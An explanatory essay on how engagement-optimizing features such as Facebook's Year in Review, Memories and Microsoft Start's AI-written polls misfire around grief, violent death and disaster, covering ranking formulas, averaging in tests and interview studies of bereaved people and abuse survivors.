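# When engagement-optimizing features should stay off: grief, violent death and tragedy

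## What are these features, and what happens when they fire at the wrong moment?

Websites, apps and chatbots contain many small features meant to hold people's attention. A social network shows people their old photos, a news site puts a poll beside an article, and a chatbot suggests the next question to ask. Companies judge most of these features by engagement signals, which are records of how people respond, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent on a page. An engagement-optimizing feature is one that a company has trained on these signals, or has launched and kept because it raises them.

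These features are usually harmless, and many people enjoy them. But when the subject is grief, violent death or disaster, a cheerful caption or a quiz can hurt the person who sees it. Two cases, almost nine years apart, show how this happens, one in which software picked out an existing photo and another in which it wrote something no one had asked for.

### Facebook's Year in Review, 2014

In December 2014 Facebook was promoting Year in Review, an album its software assembled from each user's photos and posts of the past year. Shared albums carried the default caption "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part of ..." Eric Meyer, a web design consultant and writer, had chosen not to make one. His daughter Rebecca had died of brain cancer on June 7, her sixth birthday.

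On Christmas Eve, Facebook put an ad for the feature in his feed anyway. The ad read "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and showed a picture of Rebecca. In a blog post that day, *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer wrote that the ad kept coming back with different festive backgrounds, "as if celebrating a death." In *Challenge Your Vision*, a later book chapter published by O'Reilly, he recalled clip-art partygoers dancing around her face.

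There is little doubt that popularity weighed heavily in the choice of picture, though the exact rule is uncertain. The most specific account, Van Allen's (2015) *Facebook, Google+ Sharing Personalized 'Year in Review' Content*, said that the album consisted of the 20 photos and status updates with the most likes and comments that year, and that the most popular photo became the cover. A CNN story, KSL's *Facebook's 'Year in Review' brings up tragic events*, said only that Facebook assembled the album "in part" from likes and comments. BetaNews' *Facebook apologizes for miserable, automated Year In Review posts* said that how the algorithm worked was unknown, but that it was safe to assume interaction played a role.

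Popularity is a poor guide here because a like shows that somebody responded but not why. Friends and relatives respond to terrible news too, often in large numbers. As Meyer put it, a program cannot easily determine whether a picture has many likes "because it's hilarious, astounding, or heartbreaking."

Meyer soon found the same fault in ThinkUp, a much smaller service that sent people reports on their use of social networks. It congratulated him on his most popular link on Twitter, which led to Rebecca's obituary. In *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, written three days after the first post, Meyer (2014) observed that both programs had found whatever had "the most easily-tracked response metrics" and wrapped it in upbeat copy. He knew ThinkUp's founders and thought them among the most caring people in the business, so he rejected many readers' explanation that young programmers who had never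 suffered were to blame.

Meyer did not think anyone had meant to be cruel, and he accepted that the code worked in the overwhelming majority of cases. He objected to choices that people had made around the selection. Facebook gave users no obvious way to opt out. A drop-down menu could hide the ad, but he thought far too few people knew about it. Facebook also worded and decorated the album as if everyone had had a happy year, and pushed it at people who had not asked for it.

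He proposed two fixes. Facebook should not fill in a picture until it was sure that the user wanted to see pictures from the year, and it should ask people whether they would like a preview. Those who declined could then choose whether Facebook should ask again later or never. Asking avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting who wants to look back. Meyer doubted that software could do this reliably. A mourner may not welcome even a polite question about the year, but it is much less intrusive than an unannounced photograph of a dead child.

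Jonathan Gheller, the product manager of Year in Review, emailed Meyer an apology before newspapers covered the story. He told the Washington Post that the app had been "awesome for a lot of people" but had brought Meyer "grief rather than joy," and that his team could do better. Facebook also changed the slideshow's closing line from "it's been a great year" to "see you next year," according to Engadget's *Facebook says it 'can do better' with its 'Year in Review' slideshows* (2014). Meyer apologized to Gheller's team for the backlash he had caused them at Christmas.

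Meyer spoke with Facebook's design and content teams in the spring of 2015, and that December he called the new edition "a lot more respectful and careful" in *A "Year in Review" Review* (Meyer, 2015). He was judging the tone and look of a feature Facebook had consulted him about, and he did not report whether Facebook had changed how its software picked the pictures.

Meyer was not the only user affected. Andrew Katz of Time magazine complained that his review highlighted a post about a friend's death, although the post contained the words "killed" and "sad day." Another user saw the "great year" caption with a picture of a son who had died in November, at 15 months. Facebook didn't give a number of such cases in the apologies that the press quoted, so it is unclear how common they were.

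### Microsoft's poll, 2023

Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach, died at a school in Sydney on October 25, 2023. Microsoft republished The Guardian's article about her death, under license, on Microsoft Start, its news website and app. The New York Times' *Microsoft Criticized for Embedding 'Crass' A.I. Poll Beside News Article* (2023) reported that a poll beside the article let readers vote on whether her death was murder, accident or suicide.

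Microsoft removed the poll on Monday, October 30, after the Guardian contacted the company. It had been up for four days, which would mean it appeared about a day after James died, when hardly anything was publicly known. Two years later, in *Inquest into the deaths of Lilie James and Paul Thijssen*, O'Sullivan (2025), the State Coroner of New South Wales, found that James died as a result of homicide in the context of domestic violence, so two of the three explanations that Microsoft's software had invited readers to vote on were false.

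Readers were disgusted by the poll, and some blamed Guardian journalists who had nothing to do with it. The poll was labeled "Insights from AI," with no mention of Microsoft, and sat next to a Guardian story with a journalist's name on it. One commenter called it the most "pathetic, disgusting poll" they had ever seen and said the author should be ashamed. Some commenters attacked the journalists by name, according to Ars Technica's *Inserted AI-generated Microsoft poll about woman's death rankles The Guardian* (2023). Others wanted the writer dismissed, according to Search Engine Land's *The Guardian accuses Microsoft of damaging its reputation with offensive AI-generated poll*.

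On October 31 Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that the poll was "clearly an inappropriate use of genAI," potentially distressing for James's family and damaging to the newspaper and its reporters. She reminded him that the Guardian had already asked Microsoft to keep its experimental AI away from Guardian journalism. Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023) reports that she wanted Microsoft to add a note to the poll taking full responsibility for it, to get the newspaper's explicit approval before using experimental technology on or alongside Guardian articles, and to always tell readers when generative AI had helped to create an extra feature.

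The Verge asked Microsoft whether AI had generated the poll and how its moderators had missed it (*Microsoft AI inserted a distasteful poll into a news report*, 2023). Kit Thambiratnam, a general manager at Microsoft, replied that the company had deactivated its polls on all news articles and was "investigating the cause of the inappropriate content." He added that "a poll should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature." He did not directly answer either question. Two days after Bateson's letter, the Guardian's director of public policy said that Microsoft had still not added the note.

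The question about moderators was fair, because when Microsoft launched Microsoft Start two years earlier, it had promised AI and machine learning "coupled with human moderation" in *The content you care about simplified and reinvented* (2021). Whatever that moderation covered in October 2023, it did not prevent this poll or remove it before the Guardian complained.

The poll's purpose suggests that it was an engagement-optimizing feature. The Conversation's *Do you trust AI to write the news* described it as a way to keep people engaged with the story so that they would be more likely to respond to advertisements, and cited University of Texas research which found that polls and quizzes do engage readers. It is unclear whether Microsoft trained the generator to increase engagement. Microsoft's statement did not explain how the generator worked, and none of the press reports described what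 the company had trained it on. Microsoft may have rewarded the generator for polls that drew many votes, or it may equally have taken a general language model, instructed it to write a poll for each article, and kept the feature because readers clicked.

Academic work shows that the second arrangement, in which a generator is deployed for engagement without having learned from clicks, is feasible. *UniPoll* (2023) presents a research system, unconnected with Microsoft's, that writes polls for social media posts. The system learns from existing polls on Weibo and Reddit how a question and its answer choices relate to the post and its comments. The paper recommends it as a tool to increase engagement.

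How to prevent a repeat depends on which explanation is right. If training on clicks made the generator favor lurid questions, Microsoft would need to change the training. If the generator was just good at finding the open question in a text, the mistake was the decision to run it on every article. A poll on the likely result of an upcoming sports fixture would have been harmless, according to The Conversation's piece. But an article about a fixture and one about an unexplained death both contain an unsettled question with a handful of possible answers, so software that looks for that pattern will find it in both.

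### Firing and restraint

The two products worked differently, which affects what can go wrong. Year in Review selected from things that already existed. Many products do this with a ranking model, a program that scores each item, usually by how likely the user is to click, like or comment, and puts the highest scores first. Year in Review didn't need one if Van Allen's account is right, because a count of likes and comments would have given the same list. The poll came from a generative feature, one that writes new text or makes new images. Either kind of feature can put a real, treasured photo in a grotesque setting, but a generative feature can also produce a statement or question that is itself offensive, as the three answers about James's death were.

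In both cases the feature fired. A feature fires when it shows the user something, such as a memory, a poll, a suggested question, an animation or an ad. Restraint means not firing, or firing later or in a plainer form, because of the situation. Facebook showed mild restraint toward all users when it changed "it's been a great year" to "see you next year". Restraint does not require deleting anything. One commenter on Meyer's first post kept seeing a photo of her dead parents in her feed, and pressing "I don't want to see this" crashed the app. She said she wanted to keep the picture for when she went looking for it.

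A feature can fire where restraint was called for (a false firing), as it did for Meyer and on the James article, or stay off when the user would have wanted it (a wrongful suppression). False firings make the news because there is something to photograph. Wrongful suppressions can also hurt, though they mostly go unnoticed. Another commenter under Meyer's post had lost her mother in February 2014, but her Year in Review began in April or May, and she could not edit it to add the earlier months. She called it "the opposite problem," with Facebook "somehow erasing my loss." The effect on her didn't depend on whether Facebook left those months out on purpose. Nothing suggests that it did, and a shortage of popular posts would produce the same gap.

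A third commenter's album opened and closed with pictures of herself and her father, who had died that year. It startled and hurt her, but she posted it anyway to share what the year had really been like. The same kind of picture, in the same feature, harmed one bereaved person and was of some use to another. These are remarks under a blog post from people who chose to write in, so they cannot show how many mourners feel either way. Still, switching everything off for anyone who has suffered a loss would probably deprive some of them of something useful.

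### Three kinds of sensitive context

A sensitive context is a situation in which a feature is likely to hurt or offend someone if it fires. It can arise from the content, the person or a current event, and the information software would need to detect it is in a different place in each case.

Sometimes the content itself is about a death, as with the Guardian's article and the post that Katz complained about. A system could detect this by checking the text. Almost any reader, even one with no connection to Lilie James, could see at once that a poll did not belong next to the Guardian's story.

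In other cases the content is innocent but the person looking at it is bereaved. For most parents, a photo of a smiling six-year-old is among the most welcome things a social network can show. Konrad (2017), in *Facebook memories*, reported on Facebook's own studies of On This Day, a resurfacing feature, meaning one that shows people their own old posts and photos. He surveyed users who had recently seen a memory and found that family pictures were "memory gold," especially pictures of children. These are also the pictures Meyer least wanted to be shown without warning, and the image itself may not indicate whether the person seeing it is bereaved.

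Konrad, a user experience researcher at Facebook, used the psychological term "contamination sequence" for a once happy memory that later events have made painful. His example was a post about the first day in a new job, full of friendly comments, which its author no longer enjoys after leaving that job. Facebook was working on filters for posts about violence, accidents and failed ventures, he wrote, but expected that some contamination sequences would always get through, so it also let users name people and dates they did not want to see. This leaves users to find the setting and enter the name of the person they have lost.

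These features can also misfire while a tragedy is unfolding in public. On August 5, 2018, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck the Indonesian island of Lombok. It killed at least 347 people, according to a state news agency count reported three days later in NDTV's *Facebook apologises after Lombok earthquake balloons blunder*. Indonesians posted on Facebook that they hoped people were safe, using the word "selamat," which means "safe" or "unhurt" and, in other settings, "congratulations." Facebook played an animation when someone posted congratulations, so it highlighted the word and sent balloons and confetti across the screen (Fortune, 2018).

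This feature was much simpler than the other two. A word triggered it, with no forecast of clicks and no generated text, so a better ranking model would have made no difference. The people writing were not necessarily bereaved. In an ordinary week, many people who typed "selamat" were presumably congratulating someone, and the confetti suited them. After the earthquake, a great many users were typing the same word at the same time, mostly out of fear for other people's lives.

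The three kinds of context can also coincide. The article about James described a killing, her relatives and friends could have come across it, and the story was still developing while the poll was up. In the letter, Bateson rightly raised the family's distress as a harm separate from the damage to the newspaper, because a poll that most readers would find tasteless could be far more painful for someone who had known her.

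The Financial Gazette's *Lombok quake* quotes a statement in which Facebook said that it regretted the animation's appearance "in this unfortunate context" and had "since turned off the feature locally." Five years later, Microsoft deactivated its polls on all news articles, including harmless polls about sport. Both companies responded bluntly, by switching the feature off, and only after the harm was done. Few people will miss confetti and reader polls, so little was probably lost. More would be lost by switching off a feature that shows people pictures of someone who has died, because some of them want to see those pictures.

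## Why does training on engagement lead to these failures?

Large social networks broadly rank posts by predicting what each user will do with a post and adding up the predictions. This works for most posts, but it fails when loss is involved for four reasons, and more accurate predictions would not fix most of them.

### How a ranking model scores a post

In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) described how its News Feed ranks posts. When someone opens the app, the software collects the posts that person could see, more than 1,000 a day on average. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models, trained on records of what users did with earlier posts, then estimate the probability that the person will like, comment on or share each one. The estimates depend on factors such as the type of post, its age and how often the person has interacted with its author. The software multiplies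 each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. A final pass varies the mix so that people don't get a string of videos.

As a formula, the value V of a post to one person is

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

where each Y is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight the company gives that action. X (2026) gave the same formula when it published code for its For You feed.

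Suppose a company weights a like at 1 and a comment or share at 5. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like (×1) | Chance of a comment (×5) | Chance of a share (×5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Death announcement | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.30 + 0.75 + 0.10 = 1.15 |

The death announcement scores more than three times as high. About two-thirds of its score comes from comments, because a condolence like "I'm so sorry" adds as much as a comment like "Which beach is that?"

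Putting the announcement at the top of a feed may well be right, since most people would want to know that a friend's father has died. Problems arise when a company uses the same engagement numbers for another purpose, such as choosing the cover of a festive album.

Real weights can be just as lopsided. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the configuration X published in August 2026 gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 5. If replies and reposts stand in for comments and shares, the holiday photo would score 0.21 with those weights and the death announcement 0.92.

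X also subtracts points for bad reactions. A tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. These weights also multiply predicted probabilities, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers of the code concluded. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so with a small weight they would hardly affect the ranking. In the example, a predicted 2% chance that the viewer would tap "not interested" would cancel nearly all of the announcement's 0.92. A formula like this can therefore push a hurtful post down if the model can predict that it will hurt.

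X has changed its weights since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a later release, Mick reports that X may no longer give a post points for replies if it labels the post as pushing people to reply. A death announcement doesn't push people to reply in that way, so condolences would presumably still earn it points.

### Facebook's model for On This Day

On This Day, the resurfacing feature that Konrad studied, had its own ranking model. Facebook described the model in 2016, when the feature was a year old and hundreds of millions of people had used it. After some automatic filtering, the model ranked a person's old posts to find the ones worth showing in News Feed.

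The model's inputs included information about the user, such as age, country and past responses to memories, and about the memory, such as the type of post and its age in years. The model trained in real time on people's reactions, including shares and dismissals, so someone who had shared many memories would see more of them and someone who had dismissed many would see fewer.

Facebook also ran the photos through an image recognition system, a neural network trained on millions of examples. It could label photos that showed a cat, were about skiing or included the Eiffel Tower. Facebook combined these labels with its research on which kinds of memories people appreciated.

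None of the inputs Facebook listed would show that a person in a photo had since died. Dismissals could help, but only after a painful memory had appeared. They were also imprecise, because a father who dismissed several pictures of his dead son might see fewer memories of every kind, including ones he would have liked. The engineers acknowledged they could not predict how someone would react to a particular post years later.

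A year after that, Konrad reported his analysis of the words in anonymized memories. People were more likely to share memories containing words like "miss," as in "miss your face," and less likely to share memories about food, such as "best taco ever."

A share is better evidence than a click, because it takes a decision and friends will see it, but it doesn't show why someone shared. "Miss your face" could be addressed to a friend who has moved away or to one who has died. A bereaved person might share such a post to mark an anniversary or to let friends know the day is hard. One commenter on Meyer's blog shared an album that had startled and hurt her. A count of shares also leaves out everyone who saw a memory containing "miss" and did nothing, some of whom may have been indifferent and others in tears.

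Konrad measured enjoyment separately, in his survey, and did not report how people rated memories containing "miss" or how much more often they shared them. Facebook began using themes from his research in its ranking, so the ranking may have come to favor posts about absent people, some of them dead.

Both accounts are now dated. Meta's more recent *Facebook Feed AI system* says that its models help to select content "you're most likely to engage with," but it covers the main feed, not memories. There seems to be no comparable public account of how Facebook ranks memories today, so it is unclear how much of the 2016 design survives.

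### A response to loss looks like interest

The first cause is that people respond to bad news as well as good. Meyer identified this cause, and the worked example puts it into numbers.

The best data come from Facebook. Burke and Develin, in *Once More with Feeling*, compared 14.2 million posts that users had tagged with a feeling, such as "feeling lonely," with 17.5 million posts without a tag. Posts with negative feelings got 36% more comments and 32% fewer likes. Facebook's *Support when you're feeling blue* (2016), a summary for general readers, says friends "skip the like button and instead write comments." When the feeling concerned the writer's self-worth, posts got 72% more comments. "Devastated" and "heartbroken" were among the feelings that drew the most comments.

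These are averages over all kinds of unhappiness, including annoyance, and are too small to produce the gap in the worked example. If the holiday photo had 32% fewer likes and 36% more comments, its score would fall from 0.35 to 0.32. The example assumes that a death draws far more comments than an ordinary bad day, which is very likely true, but Burke and Develin did not measure deaths separately.

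*Connective recovery in social networks after the death of a friend* (Hobbs and Burke, 2017) compared about 15,000 Facebook networks in which someone had died with similar networks around living users. Close friends of the dead person immediately interacted 30% more with one another, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook can function as safety net for the bereaved, study finds*. Because activity rises after a death, models trained on activity can easily treat mourning as enthusiasm.

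With news of a violent death, the misleading signal may be the time people spend on a post. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that ranking by how long people pause on a post would amplify content they "can't help rubbernecking." Twitter's formula did not appear to use such pauses then, but X's now gives them a small weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August 2026 code, puts it at 0.004 for each predicted second, compared with 0.5 for a like. On paper, a minute of horrified reading counts about as much as a 48% chance of a like.

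The evidence that people respond to things they don't want is stronger outside grief. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that engagement-based ranking selected for them. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg made the broader claim that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even if they later say they dislike it. *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022) applied this claim to a scale running from sadness to self-harm, though as an illustration in a talk, without data.

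### Meanings change after posting

Engagement signals record how people felt about a post at the time. If the person in the picture dies a year later, the likes remain, so a model that relies on them will still rate the picture highly and miss the contamination sequence.

Konrad pointed out that bad memories can also improve with time, which psychologists call a redemption sequence. Someone in a happy new relationship, for example, may feel better about an old breakup. A rule that hid every originally sad post would therefore miss the happy photos that now hurt and hide some sad ones that people have come to value.

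This cause matters much less for an ordinary feed. X discards posts above a certain age before scoring anything, so their meaning has little time to change. Resurfacing features show old posts by design, and the older the post, the more may have happened since. The user's reactions correct the model slowly, because a person who dismisses one painful photo today may be shown a different one tomorrow.

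### "Show nothing" is often not on the list

A ranking model puts items in order, so something always comes first. In X's published design, the software sorts posts by score and takes a set number from the top ("select top K candidates"). If every candidate is bad, it still picks the least bad ones.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how X selects 50 posts to show 35, keeping 15 spares to replace any that later safety checks remove. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below the others but stays on the list.

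In a long feed this does little harm, because few people scroll to the bottom. It matters more for a feature that shows only the top item, such as one memory or one poll.

Adding "show nothing" to the list would not be enough by itself. In the worked example, every weight is positive, so every post scores above zero. If showing nothing scored zero, any post with the slightest chance of a like would outrank it. The system will show nothing only if posts that are likely to hurt can score below zero and the company treats zero as the point at which to stop showing posts.

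Some systems have this option. On This Day, for example, could show fewer memories to people who kept dismissing them. But that adjustment depended on past dismissals, and someone who had always enjoyed the feature would have had none when a death made it painful.

### Averages hide rare harm

Companies usually decide whether to keep a feature by testing it on some users and comparing averages. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 users, 999 find the feature pleasant and spend one extra minute each in the app. The other user sees a picture of a dead child, stays away, and spends 100 fewer minutes in the app. Total use still rises by 999 − 100 = 899 minutes, or about 0.9 minutes per user, so the feature looks like a success.

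On these numbers, the average would turn negative only if at least ten users in every thousand had such an experience. But if 100 million people used the feature, even one in a thousand would be 100,000 people. Minutes in the app are also a poor measure of distress, because someone just as upset as the person who left, but who stayed to read messages from friends, would count as a gain.

In *The Users Aren't Alright*, Milton and Chancellor (2022) similarly argued, with a focus on mental illness, that standard measures of recommendation systems, such as prediction error and click-through rate (the share of people who click), do not measure how recommendations affect users at risk. They used three examples, including an online shop that recommended one suicide chemical alongside another, and did not estimate how often such cases occur.

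Asking people how they feel may not fix this, because an average of survey answers can also hide harm to a small number of users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reported that ranking changes seldom shift well-being or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. If the effects of changes that reach every user are hard to detect, harm to one user in a thousand will almost certainly go undetected.

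### How a generative feature fails differently

A poll generator fills in a fixed format, a question with a few possible answers, from whatever text it receives, so it doesn't have to choose among old posts. The poll beside the article about Lilie James was well formed when judged only as a poll.

The main problem is that the system has no option to do nothing, and this gap can come from its training data. A system like UniPoll learns from posts that already have polls, so it is never trained on a post where the right choice was no poll. The failure can therefore happen even when nobody has misread a like and no memory has changed its meaning.

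Changing the weights in a ranking formula would not help here, because the poll is not part of a ranked list where it could be moved lower. Someone has to decide whether the article should have a poll before the software writes one.

The first cause becomes more serious if a company also rewards the generator for votes. A ranking model can favor lurid material only if somebody has posted it, but a generator trained on votes could learn to write it.

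### Do platforms really maximize engagement?

Many people who have built these systems would say that the big platforms abandoned such crude methods long ago. Cunningham and colleagues make the best-documented case for this, in a paper from a workshop whose 18 participants included people representing seven major platforms. They point out that "maximizing engagement" can mean several things. A company might use predicted clicks in its formula and look at clicks in a launch test of one or two weeks, but judge its teams over six to twelve months and the whole business by how many people come back.

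Companies have also given up some engagement for quality. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also surveyed users about individual items, and Facebook has said that it bases its weights on what people call meaningful or worth their time. It has also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

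This is good evidence that platforms do not optimize large feeds for short-run engagement alone. It is weaker evidence about polls, animations and albums, which may only ever get a short test at launch. Even in a feed, these practices address some of the four causes better than others.

Surveys help most with the first problem, since they can separate what people respond to from what they value. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking random viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules identified a video as a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time, and a model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. But a question about interests doesn't suit a post about a death, and a small random sample will contain few bereaved people. Meta also still counted a 5.2% rise in engagement as a benefit.

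A survey about a new post cannot measure what the post will mean in three years. A company would have to ask again when the memory resurfaces, as Konrad did. Companies also tend to add quality scores and survey predictions to the formula as extra terms, which changes the order of the list but doesn't make it any easier to show nothing.

Longer tests do not solve the problem of averages either. They worked for trashy videos, presumably because those videos put off many viewers a little and the losses built up. But harm to mourners falls heavily on a few people. Suppose the 999 satisfied users each spend an extra minute a day in the app, and the one who leaves for good used to spend 30 minutes a day there. Total time in the app still rises by 969 minutes a day, whether the test lasts two weeks or a year.

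## What do people who have suffered a loss want from these features?

Most of the bereaved people researchers have interviewed about resurfacing features want to go on seeing pictures of the person they lost. They object more to being caught off guard, or to having a picture presented as something that will cheer them up. People who have left a partner, especially a violent one, more often want to see nothing of that person.

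The evidence comes mainly from small interview studies, most of them about Facebook. They show what kinds of wishes people have but not how common each one is.

### Bittersweet memories

*Designing for the Bittersweet* (Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker, 2022) gives the fullest account. It is based on interviews with 20 Facebook users in the United States in 2019. Konrad is the Facebook researcher who had earlier studied On This Day. Facebook showed a survey invitation at the top of the News Feed to people who had seen a memory within the past day. The survey asked what the memory was about and whether it had made them feel good, bad, both or nothing. The researchers then contacted volunteers whose memory concerned a common but painful event, such as a death or a divorce, and interviewed each for about an hour, usually within 48 hours of their seeing the memory.

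They began by looking for ways to stop such memories from appearing. But the interviewees kept calling the memories "bittersweet," and most of them wanted to see them, so the researchers changed their question. Fourteen of the 20 had mixed feelings about what they saw, five felt good and one felt bad. Sorting the paper's list of participants by type of loss gives this breakdown:

| What had happened | Good | Mixed | Bad |
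|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A breakup or divorce | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A serious illness, their own or a relative's | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Family estrangement or a difficult living situation | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the interviewees were grieving a death (in one case a dog's), and none of them called the encounter simply bad. All five good reactions came from this group, including one from a woman whose friend had been murdered six months earlier and another from a mother whose daughter had died of an overdose.

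A good reaction could still be very painful. Jeremy (the researchers changed all the names) was a stay-at-home father who felt defeated by parenthood when Facebook showed him a photo of his own father, who had died 18 years before. He felt that his father was urging him to keep going. He talked to his sister about how much they missed him, and that night he looked at the photo and cried as he went to sleep. He also found the experience beautiful, so a system that could detect only his tears would have wrongly recorded showing him the photo as a mistake.

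These figures probably make the feature look better than it is. The invitation reached only people who had just seen a memory on Facebook, so it missed anyone who had turned memories off or left the site. One interviewee had a friend who stayed off Facebook every September, the month her son had died. Another knew a widow who had deleted her account and opened a new one because she could not stand the reminders. The participants were also willing to discuss a loss with a stranger for an hour, and most lived in the South or Midwest.

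Konrad worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, which has an interest in finding that people value Memories. Meta also helped recruit the interviewees, though, according to the paper, it had no part in collecting or analyzing the data. The recruitment method is the more serious concern, because it would have favored the feature no matter who asked the questions.

### What made an encounter welcome

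Whether people wanted an encounter depended first on whether they expected it. Most interviewees opened Facebook to see what their friends were posting, not to reminisce, and many said they would rather not find a sensitive memory at the top of the feed. But they often wanted one on a birthday, a holiday or the anniversary of a death. Dana looked forward to seeing a video about her late grandfather once a year, even though she cried. She did not want it at other times because he would not have wanted the family to be sad so often.

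Four of the 20 people opened the separate Memories page every day, which let them choose when to look. But surprise was sometimes welcome. Jeremy took the photo as a sign partly because he had not gone looking for it.

People's reactions also depended on the time of day, the place and their state of mind. Cass said that seeing a happy picture of her ex-husband over breakfast could make her sad for the whole day. Susan saw a photo of her dead mother at work and could not concentrate afterward. Beth, whose friend had been murdered, had been glad to see a video of the friend. But she has depression and anxiety, and thought that seeing it during a bad episode would have been "a perfect storm of really horrible stuff." A ranking model trained on Beth's good reaction could show her another such video during a bad episode.

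Finally, people reacted to what they thought the software was trying to do. Lustig and colleagues use the term "affective sense-making" for users' attempts to work out what emotion the system is conveying. Many assumed that Facebook had chosen a post because it took the post to be happy. Mark, whose wife had died by suicide a year earlier, described enjoying the reminder of an outing he had forgotten, then immediately being reminded that she was dead. He suggested that other people might find the feature entertaining. Even when Facebook presented a post neutrally, some interviewees thought the tone was wrong because they took the act of showing it as cheerful.

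People were more forgiving when they believed that nobody could have predicted the upset. Eunice did not blame Facebook for showing her a photo of her father-in-law with a baby, because Facebook could not have known it was the last picture of the two together. Dana, who associated her grandfather with honeybees, said nobody could predict that an ad for honey might upset her. This tolerance may not extend to cases that are easier to predict, such as the post containing the word "killed" that Andrew Katz found in his Year in Review.

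The interviewees' responses to a memory were a poor guide to how they felt about it. They usually scrolled past a memory they did not want, and nobody mentioned deleting a post about someone who had died. Scarlett shared a memory of her ex-husband because she thought it was stupid of Facebook to show it to her at eight in the morning, and her friends laughed along. Hannah shared a picture of her dying sister because seeing it hurt and she wanted support from people who would understand. Facebook would record a share in both cases. Beth sent her video only to a private group of close friends, partly because she did not want to make a spectacle of the death.

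### Former partners

Lustig and colleagues found that people generally did not want to see exes or estranged relatives, because hurt or betrayal had spoiled the memories. For an earlier study, *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 adults in the United States who had come across upsetting content about a former partner on Facebook. The researchers recruited only people who had been upset, so the interviews help explain how these encounters happen but cannot show how common they are.

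Ten of the 19 described an encounter in On This Day and six described one in News Feed. Eleven had come across their ex in shared spaces, such as event pages and the comments under a mutual friend's photo. Some had more than one kind of encounter. One divorced man was shown an old message in which his wife had called him the best husband ever. This is a contamination sequence, and a model that used only the affectionate wording would have rated the message an excellent choice.

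Only four of the 19 people unfriended or blocked their ex, and seven stayed Facebook friends. Some thought unfriending was too final, because they might want to be friends again one day.

Unfriending, blocking and deleting posts often failed to keep reminders of an ex away. One man's ex-boyfriend had unfriended him, but he still saw the ex's comments on a mutual friend's page. A woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but Facebook still suggested that she befriend relatives of his new girlfriend. Another man deleted every post about his old relationship that he could find on his timeline. On This Day then showed him material that had not appeared on the timeline but was still stored in his profile.

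Pinter and colleagues explain these failures with the idea of a "social periphery," the connections that form around a relationship and outlast it. It includes in-laws, mutual friends and their new partners, and by extension the groups, events and photos that link them. Facebook's tools act mainly on the link between the former partners. If a woman unfriends her ex-husband but not his mother, he can still appear in her feed through his mother's posts. One participant followed a link to her former mother-in-law's blog and found years of daily entries about her ex-husband's life, including his new wedding.

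The study did not cover deaths, but the same problem very likely arises after one. Someone who excludes a dead brother from her memories could still see him in a photo that a cousin posts. Cutting off people on the periphery would be a worse solution than after a breakup, because they are often the people a mourner wants to share memories with. One mother in Lustig's study invited her dead daughter's friends to her house to look through the daughter's account together.

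People hesitated to erase the past even after a breakup. When the interviewer told the divorced man he could block his ex-wife from On This Day, he wondered what else he would lose and whether he wanted to "effectively erase 13 years of my life."

Some of these participants were much less forgiving than Eunice. One asked why an algorithm that could choose an ad from a single search could not detect that he had ignored his ex-girlfriend for almost two years. Others blamed themselves. The question in the paper's title came from a woman who considered herself tech-savvy and felt she had failed to manage her own account.

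### Survivors of abuse

Resurfacing did more harm to the 12 survivors of gender-based violence interviewed for Little's (2022) *Social media "ghosts"*. Resurfaced photos of a former partner made the abuser seem inescapable and weakened the survivors' sense of control over their lives. Little argued that the feature unintentionally helped abusers keep frightening and isolating their victims.

University of Alberta's *Ghosts in the machine* (2023), an account of the same research, describes a woman who would fling her phone away and then spend a couple of hours in bed. Others left their phones at home or hid them on anniversaries and Valentine's Day because they feared what might appear. They didn't want the software to show them anything on significant dates, whereas Dana wanted the video only on such a date.

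Facebook already had the protective settings Konrad had described for excluding people and dates, but 30 of the 32 participants across two studies did not know about them. Ten of Little's 12 participants did not know that Memories had any settings, including two who considered themselves media specialists. None of the 20 people in Lustig's study knew that they could exclude people or dates. When Little tried to reach the settings on a phone, it took seven steps, starting from an internet search, and the instructions did not fully match the screen.

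Little proposed that Facebook turn Memories on only for people who ask for it, and let people flag a bad photo on the spot. Meyer had similarly wanted Facebook to ask before showing anyone a picture from their year. Opting in would spare most survivors the shock, but people like Jeremy might never have turned the feature on and would have missed a photo that meant a great deal to him. That is a real drawback, though it seems acceptable if the alternative is showing people their abusers without warning.

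### Does revisiting painful memories help?

Lustig and colleagues also justified not hiding painful posts by citing experiments in which people benefited from revisiting bad experiences as well as good ones. Results from this research are more mixed than that suggests, and the experiments did not study grief specifically.

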